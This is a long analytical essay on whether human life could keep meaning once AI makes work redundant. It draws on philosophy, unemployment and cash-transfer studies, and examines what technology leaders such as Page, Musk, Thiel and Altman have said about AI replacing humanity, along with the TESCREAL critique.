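In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf argued that a life has meaning when someone loves things worth loving and engages with them in a positive way. Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock uphill forever, wouldn't have a meaningful life even if a drug made him enjoy it, because the task is worthless. Someone who does valuable work but is bored by it also lacks meaning. Wolf treats meaning as separate from happiness and morality.

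Much of what Wolf describes could survive deep redundancy. Bach is still worthy of a cellist's love even if machines play his music better. But Wolf's view is stricter than Suits's about which activities count. A man who sets out to stack ten thousand bottle caps is playing a game, but probably not one that makes his life meaningful. Some loves would also lose their usual outlet. A woman who loves her grandchildren wants to do things for them, and a doctor who cares about relieving pain may have no one left to treat.

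Thaddeus Metz's theory is harder to satisfy. According to Hammerton, Metz thinks that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which people couldn't do if machines made all human effort redundant. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be virtuous and love the good things around us. He offers a rival theory, on which a life has meaning if it serves an encompassing purpose beyond everyday concerns, which people can do without producing anything. Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against the others.

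### Which accounts of wellbeing this world would satisfy

A hedonist needs only the first line of defence. A desire theorist would say that most people would have what they want, except those who want others to depend on them.

Objective-list theorists would find friendship and knowledge in a world where machines did everything. They would disagree about whether difficulty is enough for achievement, since climbing Everest without help is difficult, but so is stacking bottle caps. Perfectionists would have some reason to be satisfied, because people could still exercise their abilities by studying Italian even if nobody needed them to. But they would object if most people chose to become fluent overnight through technology, because those people would have more skills than anyone today without having done anything to acquire them.

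The capability approach is the hardest to satisfy, because none of the five lines gives people a real say over their circumstances. Having that say depends on people's position being secure, which was assumed at the start. Whether it is secure depends on who owns the machines and who controls the state.

Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton replies that this claim needs an account of how to weigh one good against another. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that some goods can't compensate for others that have fallen below a threshold. Suppose someone scores 5 out of 10 for pleasure, 6 for friendship, 5 for achievement and 6 for control over her life. Automation changes the scores to 10, 7, 6 and 1. Her average rises from 5.5 to 6, but if each good has a minimum of 3, the change is unacceptable. Justifying the minimum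 is hard, and if it were 1, the same change would be acceptable.

### Unemployment in Marienthal

No society has replaced all human work with machines, so the evidence comes from people who lost their work or received money without working for it. The classic study is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. The textile factory in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people, had closed, leaving about three-quarters of families with no one in work. From late 1931 the researchers collected household records and diaries, interviewed families, and timed how fast people walked down the main street.

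People did less with their free time once it was unlimited. Library loans fell by half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men asked to fill in time sheets could barely account for their days. The researchers classed about 23 percent of families as unbroken, 69 percent as resigned, and 8 percent as in despair or apathetic. Jahoda later argued that a job provides other things besides pay, such as a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, shared goals and a recognised place in society.

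Marienthal was also very poor, which could explain much of this. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult equivalent, while the apathetic ones had 19. But the women, who lived on the same household income as their husbands, walked faster than the men and stopped less often. They still had children to feed and clothes to mend. This suggests that having something necessary to do made a difference apart from income, though the men had also lost more status when the factory closed.

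If nobody had a job, people might not lose status or feel ashamed for being out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they were no busier. Society no longer expected them to work. But in a world without jobs, people would still have to structure their own days.

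### Lottery winners and cash payments

The Swedish lotteries that Cesarini and colleagues used to study births also provide evidence on how wealth affects wellbeing. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Each $100,000 in winnings raised life satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign of fading. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would move a player from the 50th percentile of life satisfaction to about the 64th. Effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

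Unearned wealth didn't ruin the winners' lives, which is encouraging for a future in which people live on what they own. But most of the winners kept working. An earlier study of Swedish winners found that their annual earnings fell by only about 1 percent of the prize. These results don't show what happens when people lose the option to be useful, because the winners could choose to work less in a society that still wanted their work.

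*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that the research group OpenResearch ran with 3,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50 a month. The larger payment added about 40 percent to the average household's income.

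In the January 2026 revision of the results, those who received $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the others and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small changes in the time people spent on exercise, childcare or self-improvement. These results give little support to the hope that a leisure culture will appear by itself once people have time and money, though one or two extra hours a week is not much time in which to change how one lives.

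Wellbeing rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the control group. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for mental health, and large but short-lived improvements in stress. While the payments ran, from November 2020 to October 2023, inflation cut what $1,000 could buy by about 15 percent. Participants also knew the money would stop, which may be why their gains faded and the Swedish winners' gains didn't.

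Smaller trials have found more lasting effects. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* compares 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years, with 200 who didn't, and reports less mental distress among the recipients. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) finds lower distress among Black women in Georgia after both one and two years.

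OpenResearch's *Key Findings* presents the money as a source of agency, because recipients could be choosier about jobs. The 2026 revision found no improvement in the quality of the jobs they got. Either way, people can use a monthly payment to hold out for better work only if employers still want to hire them. We can therefore learn from cash trials how people use a financial cushion, but very little about life after full automation.

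### Cowen's "surfeit of meaning"

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicted that for a long time people will have a "surfeit of meaning", rather than the shortage others worry about, because they will have to rebuild every institution around AI. He pointed out that the United States took 40 years to make good use of electricity. He expects many people to find work gathering data for AI systems, taking part in experiments, and helping other countries adopt AI in a form they can accept.

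Cowen also expects this to be tiring. An 18-year-old who learns to use AI now will be ahead of one who waits, so young people will work very hard and enjoy their leisure much later. He thinks this continues an existing trend. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour work week, but people in rich countries have taken much of their extra leisure as longer retirements.

Cowen's forecast is plausible for a transition in which machines still need human help. He rejects the idea of mass unemployment, so he isn't describing the world Bostrom has in mind. He does mention a "very distant future" in which people play the flute or pet a sheep, and Bostrom asks whether that life would be good. Cowen also tends to treat drama as if it were meaning. A lawyer who works late because she is afraid of falling behind has plenty of drama but might find her work less meaningful than before. He estimates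 that two-thirds of well-paid professionals who succeeded by following the rules could be "toast" within 20 to 25 years.

Some of his predictions support Bostrom's fifth line of defence. He thinks audiences will care more about who made something, because an AI can't copy the fact that Taylor Swift is a woman singing about her own life. Since GPT-4 came out, he has made far more public appearances and written less. Bostrom similarly expects demand for human priests and politicians to last. But if people value human work for the personality behind it, most of the attention may go to a few stars.

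### Whether meaning is a luxury

Worrying about purpose in a world of abundance can seem misplaced when hundreds of millions of people don't have enough to eat, and a medieval peasant would have been delighted by a full refrigerator. Bayesian Investor's *deep utopia* (2024) objects that Bostrom asks his question about people like himself, academics in rich Western societies, and gives too little weight to Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. Bayesian Investor also expects his own feelings about purpose to change a great deal over a life of millions of years.

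The objection is right about priorities. Bostrom himself says that getting rid of the bad things in life might be reason enough to want this future, and nobody should go without medicine to protect someone else's sense of purpose. Eastern traditions are also a good reason not to treat one culture's work ethic as human nature. But a monk who gives up ambition does so by choice and usually has duties to his community, unlike a man whose community has no use for him.

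Even some of the poorest people in the world value work for more than the pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They offered some of them paid work, gave others the same amount of money without work, and compared both with a control group. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash alone, and 66 percent of those who had worked were willing to continue for a time without pay.

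The refugees had few other ways to fill their days, so a person with friends, hobbies and a garden might miss work much less. But the result fits the evidence from Marienthal. It also fits Oishi and Diener's finding that people in poorer countries report more meaning in their lives than people in richer ones, which suggests that many poor people already have meaning they could lose.

Rich people care about status and usefulness too. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. When nobody earns a place in society by working, people will compete for one in other ways. Cowen expects looks and charisma to count for more, which he thinks most people would welcome. Those who are neither charming nor good at games would have fewer ways to earn respect than they have now, when they can still earn it through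 useful work such as keeping a village's water running.

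## What technology leaders have said about human replacement

A philosopher such as Bostrom can only describe a future without human work, but the head of a large technology company can help to bring one about. Critics therefore collect what such people have said about human replacement. The remarks commit the speakers to very different things, and they fall into four kinds:

- **Predicting** replacement means saying that it will or may happen. A doctor who predicts a patient's death doesn't want it.
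- **Accepting** it means seeing no strong reason to object. Sutton, for example, said "I think it would be OK" if humans were holding the universe back, according to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.
- **Hoping for** it means wanting it to happen, as Faggella does if the successor is worthy.
- **Working for** it means acting in order to bring it about. A company can make replacement more likely even though its founder hopes to prevent it, so building powerful AI isn't enough to put someone in this group.

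### Larry Page's quarrel with Musk

The most quoted remark comes from a private argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page at Musk's birthday party. The public knows of it only through other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes more of Tegmark's account, in which Page also thought that if people let digital minds be free, "the outcome is almost certain to be good". Tegmark was summarising Page's position, so these may not be Page's own words.

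Musk gave his version of the quarrel under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favours humans over digital beings. Musk took part in the conversation, but he also had a great deal to gain from the story, because he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity. But Tegmark's book appeared seven years before Musk sued, so Musk can't have invented the quarrel for the trial.

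Musk and Tegmark date Musk's argument with Page to 2015. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer (Isaacson, 2023), places it at a party in 2013, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* gives 2017, when Tegmark's book came out. If the argument took place around Musk's birthday in late June 2015, it might have prompted him to co-found OpenAI later that year, but it couldn't have been what first alarmed him about AI, because he had already warned President Obama about it that May. Musk and Page may also have had the argument more than once, since Musk often stayed at Page's house and brought up the subject late at night.

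In Isaacson's account, Page asked why a machine's consciousness would be worth less than a person's. His question concerns the values sense of "pro-human" and leaves open whether he would have welcomed machines that felt nothing. International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* adds that he expected humans and machines to merge and different kinds of intelligence to compete. Together, the accounts are fairly good evidence that Page hoped for succession. They are weaker evidence that he hoped for replacement, because none records what he thought would happen to people who didn't merge. They also don't show that he worked for it. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, but it had ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

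### Musk as humanity's defender

According to Isaacson, Musk answered Page, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". He called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that people should not let go out, which suggests he had the replacement of the human species in mind.

His public posts are gloomier. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes two of them. On 3 August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main software and then hands over control. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

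Both posts are predictions, and Musk can expect humans to lose while still siding with them. The second post lacks the "hope" and "unfortunately" of the first, but it is only one sentence long, and leaving out regret doesn't necessarily mean he has stopped feeling it.

Musk's position is harder to square with his decision to start an AI company, xAI. He told Isaacson that he was starting it to make AI safe. He wanted an AI that seeks the truth above all, because he thought it would probably want to preserve humanity as "an interesting part of the universe". That is weak protection, since finding something interesting doesn't mean letting it flourish. Scientists find the smallpox virus interesting, but they keep it in freezers at two laboratories. Sutton has used nearly the same phrase for the opposite purpose, telling the Wall Street Journal that humans are the most interesting part of the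 universe for now but may not always be.

Musk has other reasons to build AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he acknowledged in court that xAI is a for-profit company. SpaceX had recently bought it and was preparing to sell shares to the public. When he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, he told DeepMind's co-founder that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". His conduct fits someone who expects superintelligence to arrive whatever he does and would rather control it himself. Such a person might sincerely want humanity to survive and still add to the competition that endangers it.

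### Peter Thiel's hesitation

On 26 June 2025, The New York Times published a recorded interview with Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him about people who see AI as a way to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine, then suggested that Thiel would surely prefer the human race to endure. According to *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025), Thiel replied "Uh", then "I don't know", and then that there were "so many questions implicit in this". When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, and added that he would also like us "to radically solve these problems". The exchange lasted about twenty seconds, according to Comment's *Awake O Sleeper*.

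Heer concludes that Thiel and other billionaires are sick of the human species. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) also opens with the exchange, as part of a wider case against the industry. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* is more careful, finding nothing "overtly monstrous" in the interview but a disturbing detachment. World's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* offers a charitable explanation. Thiel fears that people terrified of catastrophe will surrender their freedom to anyone who promises safety, so he may have heard the question as a first step towards that surrender.

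He may also have wondered what Douthat meant by the human race. He went on to talk about overcoming death, and it is debatable whether people with radically altered bodies would count as the same species.

A hesitation with so many possible causes is weak evidence. Suppose one investor in twenty hopes for replacement, and those who do are three times as likely to hesitate over the question as those who don't. If an investor hesitates, the chance that he hopes for replacement then rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. The "yes" is weak evidence too, since hardly anyone would say no to a newspaper. Thiel's addition is better evidence of his views, because nobody pressed him for it. He wants humanity to survive and also to change radically, and he didn't say which he would choose if he could not have both.

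### What a statement can prove

People's motives for supporting or opposing replacement don't determine whether it would be good. Even if Page wanted digital minds only because Google could sell them, the argument that a conscious machine matters as much as a conscious person would be just as strong as when Shiller makes it. Likewise, OpenAI's lawyer accused Musk of "sour grapes" in front of the jury, which could be true even if AI is as dangerous as Musk claims.

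A reader can check an argument without trusting the person who made it, but a promise is only as reliable as the promiser's honesty and power to keep it. What someone has said over the years is evidence about both. It can also show which sense of "pro-human" he has in mind and what he would give up to get the future he wants.

### Altman's merge and his later promise

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that superhuman AI is going to happen unless humans destroy themselves first. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant. He guessed that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

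In a post of 1 May 2026, which The Nation quotes, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them".

Altman's 2017 essay treats the bootloader outcome as one to avoid, though critics sometimes quote the sentence as if he hoped for it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes a better objection, that merging, his good outcome, would also end the human species. That would be true if merging meant everyone uploading their minds, and Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to upload his. But in the 2017 essay, merging can also mean becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which would leave the species intact.

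In 2017 Altman was pro-human in the present-people sense and perhaps the values sense, but not clearly in the species sense. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and people now alive could do well on such a team if they were able to join it. He also described humans as the first species to "design our own descendants", and nothing in the essay requires those descendants to be biologically human. The 2026 post doesn't change this much, because a tool that elevates people could also transform them.

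Altman's essay accepts a deep change in what humans are in order to avoid a war with machines. It does not discuss people who refuse that change. The Nation asks who would own the computers on which uploaded minds run, and predicts that the rich would keep everyone else out. That prediction is speculative, but ownership would matter even to people who got in. Suppose a woman uploads her mind to a company's servers and the company later doubles its fees. She would have less protection than most tenants have now, because she couldn't move somewhere cheaper and the company could switch her off if she stopped paying.

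The 2026 post states what OpenAI wants but gives outsiders no test for telling a tool from a replacement. If a firm buys software that does all of an accountant's work and dismisses her, OpenAI can still call the software a tool, because the firm uses it. The post appeared amid layoffs linked to AI, so Altman may have been thinking of the replacement of workers rather than of the human species. The post is also in tension with OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

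Altman's earlier writing is another reason to give the promise less weight. In 2017 he wrote that the mutual shaping of people and AI "probably cannot be stopped". If he still believes that, he could sincerely want to avoid replacing people but doubt that it is up to him. He may have changed his mind in nine years, as Verdon seems to have softened his position in much less. But a short post is easy to write and to abandon. His September 2026 pledge to admit outside evaluators, made after Amodei called for a slower pace, deserves more weight because outsiders can see whether he keeps it.

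### How many people hold the view

Jaron Lanier estimates that few people want AI to displace humanity, but that those who do hold influential positions. His estimate comes from a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Slashdot quotes Price as saying that theirs is "a niche position in the AI world". Landymore reports that Lanier told Price that many AI researchers regard loyalty to humans as "a reprehensible mind virus". Lanier has worked in the industry for decades and knows many of the people concerned, but he is also one of its best-known critics, and his estimate is based on his impression rather than a count.

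If he is right that few people hold this view, their jobs matter more than their number. One junior researcher in a hundred could hold it without much effect on what companies build, but if the head of one of the five leading companies did, someone who saw no great loss in human extinction might be in charge of a fifth of the most advanced work.

No large survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome replacement. Surveys have mostly asked how likely a disaster is. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher who predicts a 10 percent chance of such an outcome might be horrified by it or not mind at all.

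Evidence about the public is also indirect. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, about seven in ten adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Faggella's worthy successor would have to be conscious, so a majority seems to oppose something his plan requires. But some of them may want the ban to prevent machines from suffering, a concern many successionists share.

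To find out what people think is bad about extinction, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit had used a similar example, with a war that kills 99 percent, and thought that the step from the second outcome to the third was a much greater loss than the step from the first to the second. Fewer than a quarter of participants judged the step to extinction to be the greater loss at first, but more than three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future. People's judgments of extinction therefore depend heavily on the future they imagine losing. A successionist might hope to persuade them that machines could have that future instead, but the researchers didn't ask about this.

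### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the attitude is much more widespread than Lanier does. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians are early enthusiasts for limitless self-improvement, and singularitarians are early enthusiasts for a coming superintelligence. Cosmists want to spread intelligence through space, and Rationalists are a community that formed around online writing about clear thinking and AI. In a 2024 paper in First Monday, Gebru and Torres argued that these movements overlap, descend from twentieth-century eugenics and drove the race to build AGI. They also argue that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from harm AI does now, such as discrimination by biased algorithms.

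In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres extends the argument to e/acc. Accelerationists and longtermists attack each other in public, but Torres calls this a "family dispute" and writes that the two would be about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet wide. Both want civilisation to grow as large as possible and spread into space. Verdon wants to maximise energy use and longtermists want to maximise value, but pursuing either goal could fill galaxies with digital minds.

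Torres's best evidence on replacement comes from the longtermists' own books and papers. The philosopher Toby Ord writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now "may also squander our legacy". One of Bostrom's examples of an existential catastrophe is a future where machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness. Torres infers that Bostrom would be content for conscious machines to replace us. *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023), a post on Freethought Blogs, quotes a critic who makes a similar charge, that the movements would count some disappearances of *Homo sapiens* as good because "we" would have moved on to the next stage of evolution. The blogger replies that this "we" doesn't seem to include him, his family or his friends.

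The blogger's complaint is fair, and it applies equally to Moravec's claim that machines would be our descendants. But Torres's inference about Bostrom goes too far, because someone who lists one way to lose something hasn't said that he would be happy to lose it in another. Ord's remark also concerns people who choose to change over a very long time, whereas a company that built a superintelligence next year and lost control of it would give nobody a choice.

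Several critics object that the label treats people who disagree as a single movement. Ozy Brennan argued this in the magazine Asterisk, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have no plans to colonise space. Members also disagree about whether AI should replace humans. Barnett argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that an AI civilisation might be worth as much as a human one, while Kulveit attacked successionism on LessWrong. Both forums belong to movements that Gebru and Torres include in the bundle.

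Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Rationalist community, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen calls slowing down AI that could save lives a form of murder. Their ideas of a good distant future may be very similar, by Torres's account, but a government that followed Yudkowsky would close the laboratories that Andreessen wants to speed up.

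Torres can answer that some opponents of AI object only to the wrong successor. According to The Nation, Yudkowsky once said he would sacrifice "all of humanity" if that were the only reliable way to bring good superintelligent beings into existence. If he meant it, he would accept replacement under some conditions, even though he campaigns against the AI that companies are building. Torres is right that someone can oppose extinction by AI today without believing that humans should be kept for good. But membership in a movement is poor evidence of which replacement, if any, a person would accept. A transhumanist probably thinks people should be free to alter their bodies, and may want that freedom so that he and everyone he loves can go on living.
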